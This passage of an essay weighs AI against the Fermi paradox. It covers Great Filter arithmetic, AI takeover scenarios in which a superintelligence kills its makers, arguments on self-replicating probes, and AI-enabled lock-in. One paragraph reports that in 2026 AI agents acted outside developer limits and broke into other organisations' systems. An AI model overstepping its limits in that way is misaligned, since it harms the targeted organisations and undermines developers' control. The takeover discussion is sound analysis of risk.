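The factor of 0.01 depends on the optimistic assumption that one habitable planet in ten produces an advanced technical civilisation. If the chance were one in a million, a lifetime of 200 years would give an average of 0.00002 civilisations, and the Galaxy would be silent whatever effect AI had.

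L is an assumption too. The Conversation article gives a figure of under 100 years and shows where it comes from. The period starts in 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, and ends in 2040, Garrett's estimated date for superintelligence on Earth. That is 80 years, part of it a forecast, for a single species that has not yet died out. (Put into the formula, 80 years gives 0.8 civilisations, slightly fewer than the "handful" he mentions.)

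Garrett then observes that such a short L is consistent with the failure to detect anything, but much longer lifetimes are consistent with it too. With an L of 10,000 years, his formula gives a hundred civilisations among roughly 100 billion stars, or one per billion stars. A hundred civilisations could easily have escaped notice because, as Garrett himself points out, radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to pick up even from nearby stars, and large radio telescopes see very little of the sky at once.

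Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the silence and ask how long civilisations could last without contradicting it. Their formula is

N = N_EH × f × L / L_s

where N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, f is the fraction that ever produce a technological civilisation, and L_s is how long such a planet can support life. They take a million planets, set f at its maximum of 1, and put L_s at 5 billion years. This gives N = L / 5,000. If humanity is the only technological civilisation in the Galaxy today, the typical lifetime should be no more than about 5,000 years.

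Even that limit is stricter than needed to explain the silence. Two civilisations alive at the same time would typically be about 21,000 light-years apart, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take roughly 200,000 years to cross the gap. Rahvar and Rouhani therefore conclude that lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years are also consistent with the silence, and that it becomes hard to explain only when lifetimes are well above 100,000 years. They describe their figures as upper bounds, not predictions, and list AI as one possible cause of collapse alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

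The difference between 100 years and 5,000 comes mostly from the papers' assumptions. Both papers call these optimistic, but Garrett's imply that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every 100 years, while Rahvar and Rouhani's imply one every 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, and their maximum lifetime falls from 50,000 years at the low end of that range to 500 years at the high end.

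They overstate one of their supporting arguments when they say that signals from any civilisation that broadcast in the Galaxy during the past 100,000 years should be reaching Earth now. If a civilisation 1,000 light-years away started transmitting 50,000 years ago and stopped after 1,000 years, its last signals passed Earth 48,000 years ago. Astronomers see each star at only one moment of its past, so they would miss most short-lived civilisations even with perfect instruments.

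### How strong the filter must be

An estimate of one or two civilisations at a time understates the problem, because N leaves out civilisations that have already fallen silent, and settlers or machines they sent out a billion years ago could be here by now. If a new civilisation appears every century, as Garrett's inputs imply, and the rate has been steady for five billion years, the Galaxy has produced 50 million civilisations. On his account, almost all of them went through an AI transition and none left a visible trace.

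Suppose n civilisations have reached advanced AI and each independently has a chance p of expanding visibly. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand civilisations, this stays above 5 per cent only if p is below about 0.003. For large n, the limit on p is roughly 3/n. The table shows this limit for several values of n, along with the number of civilisations that would survive at two different death rates.

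| Civilisations that reached AI | Highest p that leaves a 5% chance of seeing none | Survivors if AI kills 90% | Survivors if AI kills 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 | 1 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 million | 6 in 100 million | 5 million | 50,000 |

If AI destroyed 90 per cent of a thousand civilisations, about 100 would survive. For us to see no sign of them, each survivor would need to have less than a 3 per cent chance of expanding visibly. AI would then have reduced the number of civilisations that might expand by a factor of ten, and something else would have to reduce it by a further factor of more than thirty. With Garrett's figure of 50 million civilisations, even a 99.9 per cent death rate would leave 50,000 survivors whose lack of visible expansion needs explaining.

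Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, measures the filter in powers of ten. None of the more than 10²⁰ visible stars has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter spans at least twenty powers of ten. If a tenth of these, two powers of ten, still lie ahead, humanity's chance of ever spreading to the stars is below 1 per cent. An AI transition that killed nine civilisations in ten would account for one power of ten out of twenty.

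The arithmetic treats each civilisation's fate as independent, so a shared cause of failure would change it. If some fact about minds or computers made advanced AI impossible for anyone to control, all civilisations might fail, whether there were a thousand or 50 million. A believer in the AI filter needs a cause of this kind. Garrett offers rivalry, haste and misjudgement, which may be widespread but would surely vary between species.

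### Machines that outlive their makers

So far the calculation has treated a dead civilisation as an invisible one. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), Katja Grace, who studies the risks and future of AI, argued that this is a mistake in the case of AI, because people can die without preventing the settlement of space. A superintelligence that replaced its makers would presumably be better at reaching other stars than they were. The makers would be gone, but an observer elsewhere would still see something spreading. Grace made the same point about copied human minds and repressive governments, which could destroy much of what people value and still expand.

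In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she goes further and says that a star has passed the entire Great Filter if it gives rise to an AI that takes over everything it can reach. If such an AI is in humanity's future, humanity must be about the first civilisation in its past light cone to get this far, and the whole filter must be behind it. *The great filter is early or AI is hard* states the argument briefly. If AI can easily colonise the universe, the filter must act before anyone builds AI. Since humans may be close to building it, either the filter is in the past or AI is harder than it looks.

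This creates a difficulty for a filter of the kind Garrett describes. If AI kills 99 per cent of a thousand civilisations and then expands, there will be 990 expanding machine civilisations. Raising the death rate to 100 per cent adds ten more. As long as the AI survives, a higher death rate therefore leaves more civilisations to detect.

Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that someone who is confident that most of the filter lies ahead should doubt that hostile, expanding AI is the main danger, because many civilisations would already have produced it and it would be visible. Lewis quotes Hanson's remark that, for this reason, the disaster awaiting civilisations can't be an unfriendly superintelligence. Someone who is confident that such AI is the main danger should instead conclude that few civilisations ever reach humanity's level. Miller, in *When two existential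 risks are better than one*, likewise treats a filter ahead and unfriendly AI as alternatives, of which humanity faces at most one.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis gives the example of a universe in which intelligent life almost never evolves and only one in ten civilisations survives its AI transition. AI would be extremely dangerous there, but the sky would be silent because intelligent life is so rare.

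Garrett thinks postbiological civilisations could spread throughout the Galaxy, but he treats the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. A superintelligence that has eliminated its makers is a postbiological civilisation, so this absence is evidence against frequent takeovers by lasting, expanding machines, one of the two disasters he describes. A reader of Centauri Dreams noticed a related gap in the argument, asking why an AI that could help its makers explore space would not explore it by itself.

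### Whether the machines could disappear as well

Grace's argument assumes that the AI survives, keeps working and has some reason to expand. If any of these assumptions is usually false, AI could still be the filter.

The simplest possibility is that both sides die, as in Garrett's nuclear war. This can happen if the war comes while the machines still depend on people and on factories that the war destroys. AI then only makes an older danger worse, and superintelligence plays no part in the explanation. As with older explanations based on war, almost every inhabited planet would have to suffer total destruction. One commenter on *The great filter is early or AI is hard* suggests that species tend to destroy themselves just before they can build AI. Another finds this unlikely, because different civilisations would discover technologies in different orders, and the fatal one would have to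 come immediately before superintelligence every time.

The destruction must also be permanent. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that Earth can support life for about another 1.5 billion years. Visible many-celled life is only about half a billion years old, and brains have grown fairly steadily since it appeared. A disaster that killed every human but left animals, or even complex cells, would therefore delay the next technological species without ruling one out.

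Suppose that a new technological species takes 100 million years to evolve after each collapse. A planet like Earth would get fifteen more attempts on top of the first. If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of ending in mutual destruction, the chance that all sixteen would fail is only about 19 per cent. To keep the planet's overall chance of success below 0.003, each attempt would have to fail about 99.98 per cent of the time. The spacing of 100 million years is a guess, and successors may never evolve on some planets, but extra attempts always make the required death rate higher. (Garrett's engineered virus has the same weakness, as it kills one species and leaves the rest of the biosphere alone.)

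A second reply is that AI might destroy its makers before it can survive without them. Designing a lethal virus takes laboratories and a knowledge of biology, but to outlive its victims an AI must also keep power stations running, mine ore, make new chips and repair the machines that do all this. If AI becomes able to kill its makers well before it can maintain itself, there is a period in which it could end a civilisation and then stop working within a few years. That period ends at Ivliev's threshold, when AI can run and extend an industry with little help.

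The most promising reply is that AI destroys its civilisation before the AI can maintain itself. This would explain why nothing is left to see, without requiring the AI to be suicidal. A system might misjudge its dependence, or people might use it to make a weapon that got out of control. But a capable AI with long-term plans would have strong reason to wait until it could maintain itself, so the disasters would have to come mainly from careless systems or from careless people using them.

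Such disasters would also have to be very frequent. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years and every civilisation that survives it becomes visible, the risk of a fatal disaster must be about 11 per cent a year for only three civilisations in a thousand to survive, and about 28 per cent a year for only six in 100 million. If AI improves so fast that the period shrinks to ten years, these figures rise to 44 and 81 per cent. Fast progress in AI supports Garrett's claim that AI arrives before the settlement of other planets, but it also leaves less time for a disaster that kills both sides.

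The remaining reply is that AI might survive for a while but have no lasting goals. Commenters on *The great filter is early or AI is hard* give several versions. The makers might have restricted their AI to a single source of energy and material as a safety measure, leaving it with no interest in anything beyond the planet. Or the AI might care only about ending suffering and destroy all life on its planet for that purpose, after which it could stop.

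Nobody can rule out such systems. But the motive Garrett suggests for killing the makers is a concern with efficient computation, and an AI with that motive would have a reason to expand, since more energy and hardware would help it compute. A lack of goals can explain the silence only if nearly all AIs that kill their makers do so for some purpose that the killing completes. That is a strong claim about machines built by different species, and often by rivals within one species. If the AI stayed at home and carried on thinking, the civilisation would not have ended in the relevant sense, and the AI's choice to stay there would explain the silence.

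Some commenters reject the assumption that anything can travel between stars. Machines might nearly always break down on the way, however intelligent they were. That would answer Grace's objection, but it would also make the AI disaster unnecessary as an explanation, since civilisations that survived their AI could not travel between stars either.

### Expert estimates of the risk on Earth

The largest survey on the question is one that Grace herself led. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), she and her colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, collected in late 2023. Different groups of respondents received differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

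| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A loss of control over AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the 10 per cent should not be higher than the 5 per cent above it. Many respondents probably had no firm estimate and reacted to the wording. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

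*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that used a narrower question, the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. These medians were about eightfold apart even after the two groups had exchanged arguments. Both studies predate the AI systems of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

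Taken at face value, these numbers are far below what the filter requires. If 5 per cent of a thousand civilisations died in their AI transitions, 950 would remain, but a silent sky is consistent with at most about three that were likely to expand visibly. The survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, in which humans might live on under the control of machines, and extinction caused by an AI that then spreads, neither of which would hide a civilisation. The probability that makers and machines die together must therefore be lower than 5 per cent, though nobody seems to have asked about it separately.

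A researcher who answers 5 per cent may mean that there is a one in twenty chance that no civilisation can control advanced AI, rather than that one civilisation in twenty would fail. This reading is more favourable to the AI filter, because it allows that AI might kill nearly all civilisations. But the researcher would still think this unlikely, and would still have to explain what happened to the machines.

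Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems is more direct but covers much less. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some broke into other organisations' systems. These cases show that developers do not yet reliably control their most capable agents, and Garrett's second disaster requires such a failure of control. The cases do not show that an agent could kill a population or keep an industry running afterwards, and the companies involved stopped the agents and paused their work.

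Settling whether AI explains the silence would take evidence from more than one planet. Even if AI destroyed humanity, that would barely help us tell whether it destroys every civilisation or only nine in ten, which is much too few to explain the silence. Our destruction would be only about 1.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

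## The view that AI leads to expansion across space

An AI that can run an industry without its makers could, in principle, take that industry to other stars. On this view, the AI transition normally ends in expansion, with or without the civilisation that started it. If so, as Grace argued, the lack of any sign of aliens implies that almost no civilisation within reach of Earth has built advanced AI.

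### Why machines travel better than living crews

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, considered how a living crew might cope with the distances between stars. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, takes 88 years. The travellers would have to hibernate, live for thousands of years or raise several generations on board, and Hart thought the last option relied least on future scientific advances. He mentioned ships run by robots only as a highly speculative possibility.

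He was less worried about fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. If a third of that energy moves the ship, the ship needs about twice its own mass in fuel to reach a tenth of the speed of light. It must also carry the fuel it needs to stop, so at departure the ship and its fuel together have about nine times the mass of the ship alone.

Advanced AI reduces most of these problems. A machine needs no food, air or company, and it can shut down for the journey. It can also be much lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that a crewed ship able to found a new industry would weigh thousands of tons, but think a 30-gram machine might do the same job. By Hart's ratio, a 1,000-ton ship needs about 9,000 tons of fuel and a one-kilogram probe needs nine kilograms. Hanson thought in 1998 that self-copying machine intelligences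 weighing under a kilogram might be possible within a few centuries.

The physicist Frank Tipler based his argument on self-replicating probes. Ornstein's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) remarks that he replaced the human-like colonists of earlier arguments with machines because such colonists would be fragile and expensive to support. Tipler's probe carries a universal constructor. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* quotes him defining this as a machine that can make any device, including a copy of itself, if it has the materials and a program. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he points out that a civilisation has to pay for only enough probes to ensure that one copies itself in another system, a small number, and that reaching the rest of the Galaxy then costs it nothing.

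Such a probe would need a capable AI on board to find ore on an asteroid nobody has seen before and repair faults nobody predicted. If it sent a question home from 100 light-years away, it would wait 200 years for an answer.

### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no beings from space live on Earth now. He imagined humans sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sending out its own. If ships travelled at a tenth of light speed and colonies didn't pause between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted as long as a voyage, the crossing would take roughly twice as long.

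Hart rounded the figure up to two million years, about 1/5,000 of the age of the Galaxy. If other spacefaring species exist but have not had time to reach us, the first species able and willing to travel between stars took about 5,000 of these periods to appear, and humanity, the second, appeared less than one period later. Hart thought this too great a coincidence to believe.

Tipler estimated that probes with rockets like those of his own day could fill the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so this would require an average speed of only about 100 kilometres a second. The time spent copying probes would add little to the total. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the engineer Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design for a probe that needed 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, 38 doublings would take 19,000 years and turn one probe into enough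 for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars.

The Hart–Tipler conjecture is that no other advanced civilisation has ever arisen in the Galaxy. Travel times show that a wave of probes would probably have arrived if anyone had launched one long ago, but the conjecture also requires that any advanced civilisation would launch one. Tipler made this assumption explicit in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), writing that intelligent life inevitably leaves its home planet and never stops expanding. A general tendency of AI to expand would give this assumption some support.

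Freitas himself rejected the argument, calling it a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). Haqq-Misra and Baum point out in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that the reasoning fails if nobody can say whether we would probably have noticed visitors. Fact A rules out settlers on Earth, but not a dormant machine on an asteroid.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that occurs in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do. The second assumption makes very large projects possible because machines could build more machines to do the work.

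The project begins with power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and collectors in orbit around it, could capture much of that. Armstrong and Sandberg take the material from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. The process works as follows:

1. Machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mining equipment. A tenth of the energy throws material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost.
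3. Over five years, factories turn the material into new collectors and place them in orbit. Half the planet is suitable for this.
4. The collectors beam a third of the energy they receive back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

Each batch of collectors powers the construction of a larger one, so growth is exponential. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Half the planet, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, far thicker than a mirror needs to be.

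Armstrong and Sandberg base their estimate of 30 grams per probe on nature. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, yet each can grow into an oak, a large solar-powered structure made from local material. A fixed launcher at home accelerates the probes, but each must carry the fuel it needs to stop, and that fuel makes up nearly all of its weight at launch. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's results for three kinds of braking rocket, assuming that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable energy and the launcher wastes half of that.

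| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Weight at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time the swarm needs to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

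The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case. The argument depends little on the bold assumption that a 30-gram machine can build an industry on an unfamiliar asteroid. With Freitas's 500-ton design, the launches take thousands of years, which is still a tiny part of the history of a galaxy.

The probes fly directly to their targets, since a longer flight through empty space needs no extra fuel. On arrival, each builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of copying are enough to reach nearly every star.

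Armstrong and Sandberg then calculate how many galaxies could have sent a probe that reached Earth by now. The total is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed. Numbers this large make it much harder to explain the lack of any sign of other civilisations by extinction. They think a civilisation could launch its probes within a few decades of acquiring dangerous technologies, so disaster would have to destroy almost every civilisation in that interval, across millions of galaxies.

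### Reasons to leave

Resources and safety help with almost any goal, which is the usual reply to the objection that a civilisation able to expand across space might see no point in it. An AI that wants to solve equations, protect its makers or preserve wildlife can do more with the energy of a second star. Hanson expects colonists to value a new system mainly for its atoms, usable energy and location. Spreading out also protects against nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery adds that any very old species must eventually leave its dying star, and that a cautious one would want to know who else is out there.

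Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that disagreements could also motivate expansion. Some factions may want to settle the universe for religious or moral reasons. Others may want to escape their rulers, and if they travelled fast enough, they could get so far away that nobody could ever catch them. The rulers might send out "police probes" first to prevent this. Even a civilisation content to leave the universe alone might occupy it for fear that a rival would.

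One reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objects that a one-way probe brings its sender no return on the investment. This is a reasonable objection for a sender who wants something sent home, but it doesn't apply to an AI that wants as much of something as possible to exist, no matter where. A modest goal, such as keeping one planet comfortable, might justify a few outposts for safety but hardly expansion to a billion galaxies. The claim that expansion serves "almost any goal" therefore holds for goals without an upper limit and for anyone afraid of rivals, but is much weaker in other cases.

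Where civilisations or factions differ in whether they spread, those that spread end up with nearly all the space. This selection effect makes the motives of a typical civilisation less important. If 999 of a thousand civilisations stay at their home stars and one fills the Galaxy, the 999 hold only about four in every billion occupied systems.

Hanson has argued that selection would also act among the colonies of a single civilisation. Colonies that send out the earliest and fastest ships would found most of the later colonies, until settlers at the frontier cared about little except speed. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this requires many short hops from colony to colony. Direct launches would involve only two or three generations of colonies, too few for values to drift far, so an expanding civilisation could stay much as its founders made it.

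### Whether one expander is enough

Hart applied the same point to explanations of the silence based on what aliens want, which have to hold for every species at every stage of its history. For example, the inhabitants of a planet around Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, but changed their minds one or two thousand years later. Even if they never did, we could infer nothing from their choice about the civilisations around Procyon, Sirius and Altair.

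Even a tiny chance of expansion can become large over long periods. Suppose a civilisation able to expand has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to do so in any thousand years. Over a billion years, its chance of never starting is about 37 per cent. For five such civilisations, the chance that none starts is below 1 per cent. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues, who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the lack of signs of other civilisations by a choice that all of them must make.

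As with AI disasters, a cause shared by all civilisations would change this result. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation, so those that survive grow slowly. A physical limit is a more plausible shared cause than a common preference, because it applies to every species. If a civilisation founded one colony every thousand years, and no colony ever founded another, it would hold ten million systems after ten billion years. That is one in every 25,000 stars in the galaxy, so it could easily have missed Earth.

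Ellery answers that limits of this kind apply to growing populations. Self-replicating probes use materials they find on the way and don't strain their makers' resources, so he thinks these limits solve the puzzle only if such probes are impossible. Slow growth could also be a deliberate choice, but every civilisation and every colony would have to keep making it. AI might produce agreement if superintelligent systems with different origins reasoned to the same conclusions. But if the argument about resources and safety is right, they would agree to expand.

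Policing could remove the need for agreement. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that one early civilisation could have seeded this part of the universe with probes that stop anyone else from building their own. A single decision, fixed in the probes' programming, could then keep the region quiet permanently. The first civilisation to expand would usually have time to do this. If two civilisations in the Galaxy begin to expand at random moments in a five-billion-year period, the chance that they start within two million years of each other is less than one in a thousand. However, this scenario still assumes that a civilisation expanded to fill the Galaxy, and it explains the silence by how little the probes disturb their surroundings.

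Carl Sagan and William Newman, Tipler's best-known critics, proposed that some civilisations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan that found these predators generally would not reduce the number of probes much. Ellery explains that predator and prey populations tend to rise and fall in cycles, so both survive.

Another objection is that a civilisation could expand without reaching everywhere. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis modelled interstellar settlement using percolation theory, which describes how a liquid moves through a porous material. In his model, ships can reach only nearby stars, and each new colony has a fixed probability of sending out settlers. Colonies that don't send any act as barriers. If the probability is below a certain threshold, every wave of settlement eventually stops. Just above the threshold, the wave continues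 for ever but leaves large empty regions behind, and Earth could be in one of them.

On a simple cubic grid, where each colony has six neighbours, the threshold is about 31 per cent. The gaps shrink quickly as the probability rises above it. If 90 per cent of colonies send out settlers, the chance that all six of a star's neighbours fail to do so is one in a million. Large gaps therefore require the probability to be close to the threshold for every civilisation that expands.

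Later simulations have added moving stars and colonies that die out, and some also leave unvisited regions among settled ones. Ellery objects that all such models describe populations looking for somewhere to live. A probe needs only raw material, which most stars have, and it can search every system in turn. Direct launches weaken the percolation model further, because a neighbour that refuses to send ships cannot block a probe that flies past it. Percolation is therefore a good reason to doubt that biological settlers would fill the Galaxy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines would.

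### Kipping's filling universe

In June 2026 David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended the Hart–Tipler argument to the whole universe. He left out motives, biology and the details of the technology, and kept three parameters:

- λ is the rate at which an untouched galaxy starts a wave of expansion by itself.
- u is the speed at which each wave travels.
- t_start is the earliest time after the Big Bang at which a wave can begin.

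Kipping calls the waves infections, in a purely mathematical sense. They could be self-replicating probes or anything else that spreads by itself and permanently prevents a region from producing observers like us. He treats each galaxy as filling at once, because crossing a galaxy takes little time compared with the age of the universe.

A galaxy stays untouched until time t only if it starts no wave and no wave arrives from elsewhere. The chance that it starts none is exp[−λ(t − t_start)]. To find the chance that none arrives, Kipping works out how far a wave that began at an earlier time t′ has travelled. This distance is

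χ = u × ∫ dt″ / a(t″), taken from t′ to t

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Dividing by a allows for the expansion of space during the journey. Any galaxy inside a sphere of radius χ could have sent a wave that has already arrived. Multiplying the sphere's volume by λ and by n, the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and then adding up over all starting times, gives the average number of arrivals. The fraction of galaxies filled by time t is therefore

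f = 1 − exp[ −λ(t − t_start) − (4π/3) × n × λ × ∫ χ³ dt′ ]

with the integral running from t_start to t.

Kipping's cautious value for t_start is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. He gets it by adding Earth's age to the date by which rocky planets are known to have existed. He considers 4.5 billion years more realistic, though that requires either planets almost as old as the universe or faster evolution than on Earth. The table shows how few seeds (galaxies that start a wave) are needed to fill half the universe by today.

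| Speed of waves | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Seeds needed | The same per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies | 1 per 24 quadrillion |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies | 1 per 100 quadrillion |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies | 1 per 100 quintillion |

The numbers are so small because each wave covers so much space. A wave that started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of light speed would by now have covered about three million galaxies. A wave travelling ten times as fast would have covered a thousand times the volume.

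These figures are for launches, and civilisations may be much more common. If one star in a billion has had a technological civilisation, then 100 quadrillion stars have had 100 million of them. A single launch among those 100 million would be enough to half-fill the universe.

Kipping describes the filling as a "rapid phase transition" because small changes in the parameters take the universe from nearly empty to nearly full. In his formula, if a given rate λ fills half the universe, a tenth of that rate fills 7 per cent and ten times that rate fills 99.9 per cent. Similarly, if half the universe is filled at an expansion speed of a tenth of light speed, doubling the speed fills 99.6 per cent. Nobody knows λ to within many powers of ten, and only a narrow part of that range would leave the universe about half full.

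The change is much less rapid over time. Under Kipping's simpler formula for a universe that contains only matter, a universe that is half full today needs more than 11 billion years to become 99.9 per cent full. The accelerating expansion of the real universe would slow the waves further. Centauri Dreams compares the change to water turning to steam, which suggests that a half-full universe fills up soon afterwards.

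Kipping's phase transition is also separate from the one that AI might cause inside a civilisation. His is a change in the state of the universe, and it depends on the number and speed of the waves and when they began. A civilisation's AI transition affects his model only through λ. A society could start a wave whether its transition took ten years or ten thousand.

Kipping's preprint rules out less than one might infer from its numbers. He assumes that the waves suppress observers, so his argument doesn't apply to probes that leave inhabited planets alone. He also concedes that we might live in one of the remaining gaps. How unlikely that is depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. Jay Olson's 2015 model allows for delays, competing strategies and the use of resources, and the "grabby aliens" model of Hanson and colleagues adds hard steps. Kipping omitted such details so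 that a dispute over one of them could not discredit the whole argument.

### Doubts about the machines

All of these calculations assume that the probes work. One reader of Centauri Dreams objects that nobody knows whether a machine can survive the journey and keep making good copies of itself, and that calling the machine "sufficiently advanced" doesn't show that one is possible.

The best-developed objection concerns copying errors. In 2015 Axel Kowald argued that these errors would accumulate over generations until the probes failed, which would explain why we find none. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect the program, precise measurement and calibration can keep the parts to specification, and a limit on the number of generations can stop a line of probes before it accumulates too many errors.

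The generation limit suits some routes much better than others. Crossing the Galaxy in hops of ten light-years takes about 10,000 generations. If each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that every copy is sound is about one in 22,000 for a line of 10,000 and 99.7 per cent for a line of three. Branching would make up for many losses, since a wave of probes keeps growing as long as they multiply faster than they fail. Faults that change a probe's behaviour without disabling it are more worrying, because its copies would inherit them. Direct launches largely avoid the build-up of copying faults.

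Dust is a greater danger to fast probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, which at 99 per cent of light speed means a grain of about a billionth of a gram. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design, and the formula shows why. With ten times as much dust, R rises to about 700 trillion.

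Slower probes cope far better with dust. At half the speed of light, R is below 2, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about a thousand at most. Launching that many probes would take the swarm about ten days instead of half an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg nonetheless expect that much dust to make travel beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours difficult. Dust is far thicker inside galaxies, and they suggest that probes might first have to move to staging points outside the Milky Way.

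The probes' AI is unproven too. Ellery doubts that language models are suited to the job, because they learn from text and have no direct contact with the physical world. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. He also wants the AI to be capable enough to run a mine and a factory yet restricted enough to do no harm. Safe probes would therefore depend on solving the control problem, which Garrett expects civilisations to fail to do.

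Nobody has yet built a machine that can mine rock, refine it and assemble a complete copy of itself. Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors and, in an abstract quoted by Centauri Dreams, reports a way to print neural network circuits from similar materials. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* treats this work as evidence about aliens, arguing that if humans are already developing the technology, other species should have done so long ago. Living things prove that self-copying is possible, but a probe on an asteroid would have to do it with rock and sunlight, without the soil, air and water available to an acorn.

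A probe must also be able to make all of its own parts. If it could make everything except a one-gram processor, it would have to carry processors for all its descendants, and enough for one probe at each star in the Milky Way would weigh 250,000 tonnes.

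## The view that AI fixes values and institutions for good

If advanced AI lets a civilisation fix its values or institutions for millions of years, its decision to expand or to stay at home could last just as long. Such lock-in would counter Hart's argument that a choice not to launch interstellar probes doesn't last, because some later generation will decide differently.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could fix values and institutions for good. Their report addresses a gap in the work of Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he had listed the claim that AI could keep societies stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of his case for this century's importance, because no detailed technical report supported it.

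### Why nothing has lasted so far

Past regimes have fallen in many ways. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich ended after 12 years when it lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish conquistadors and their local allies after about a century. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Armies have joined revolts or stood aside and let them succeed. New technology has changed what people believe, as when printing helped Protestantism spread.

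Even a ruler who avoids all this eventually dies, and the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that the key to a long-lived totalitarian state is solving the problem of succession. In his view, as long as freer countries exist, such a state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their faith in the system or fall behind its rivals. Succession may matter less than he thought, because Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

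Written records also give founders little control over their successors. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a technology they never imagined.

Advanced AI could weaken each of these obstacles. An AI system doesn't age, and an assassin can't kill it if copies run in many places. Founders could leave behind an AI they had taught in detail, or a digital copy of a human brain, to answer questions about new cases. Loyal machines could replace soldiers and officials who might change sides. A single world authority would have no neighbours to invade it or attract its subjects. Once it ran out of important things to invent, new technology would no longer destabilise it.

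### Storing values without errors

The argument begins with the fact that computers store information as discrete numbers, so an authority can make exact copies of its values and compare the copies to find damage.

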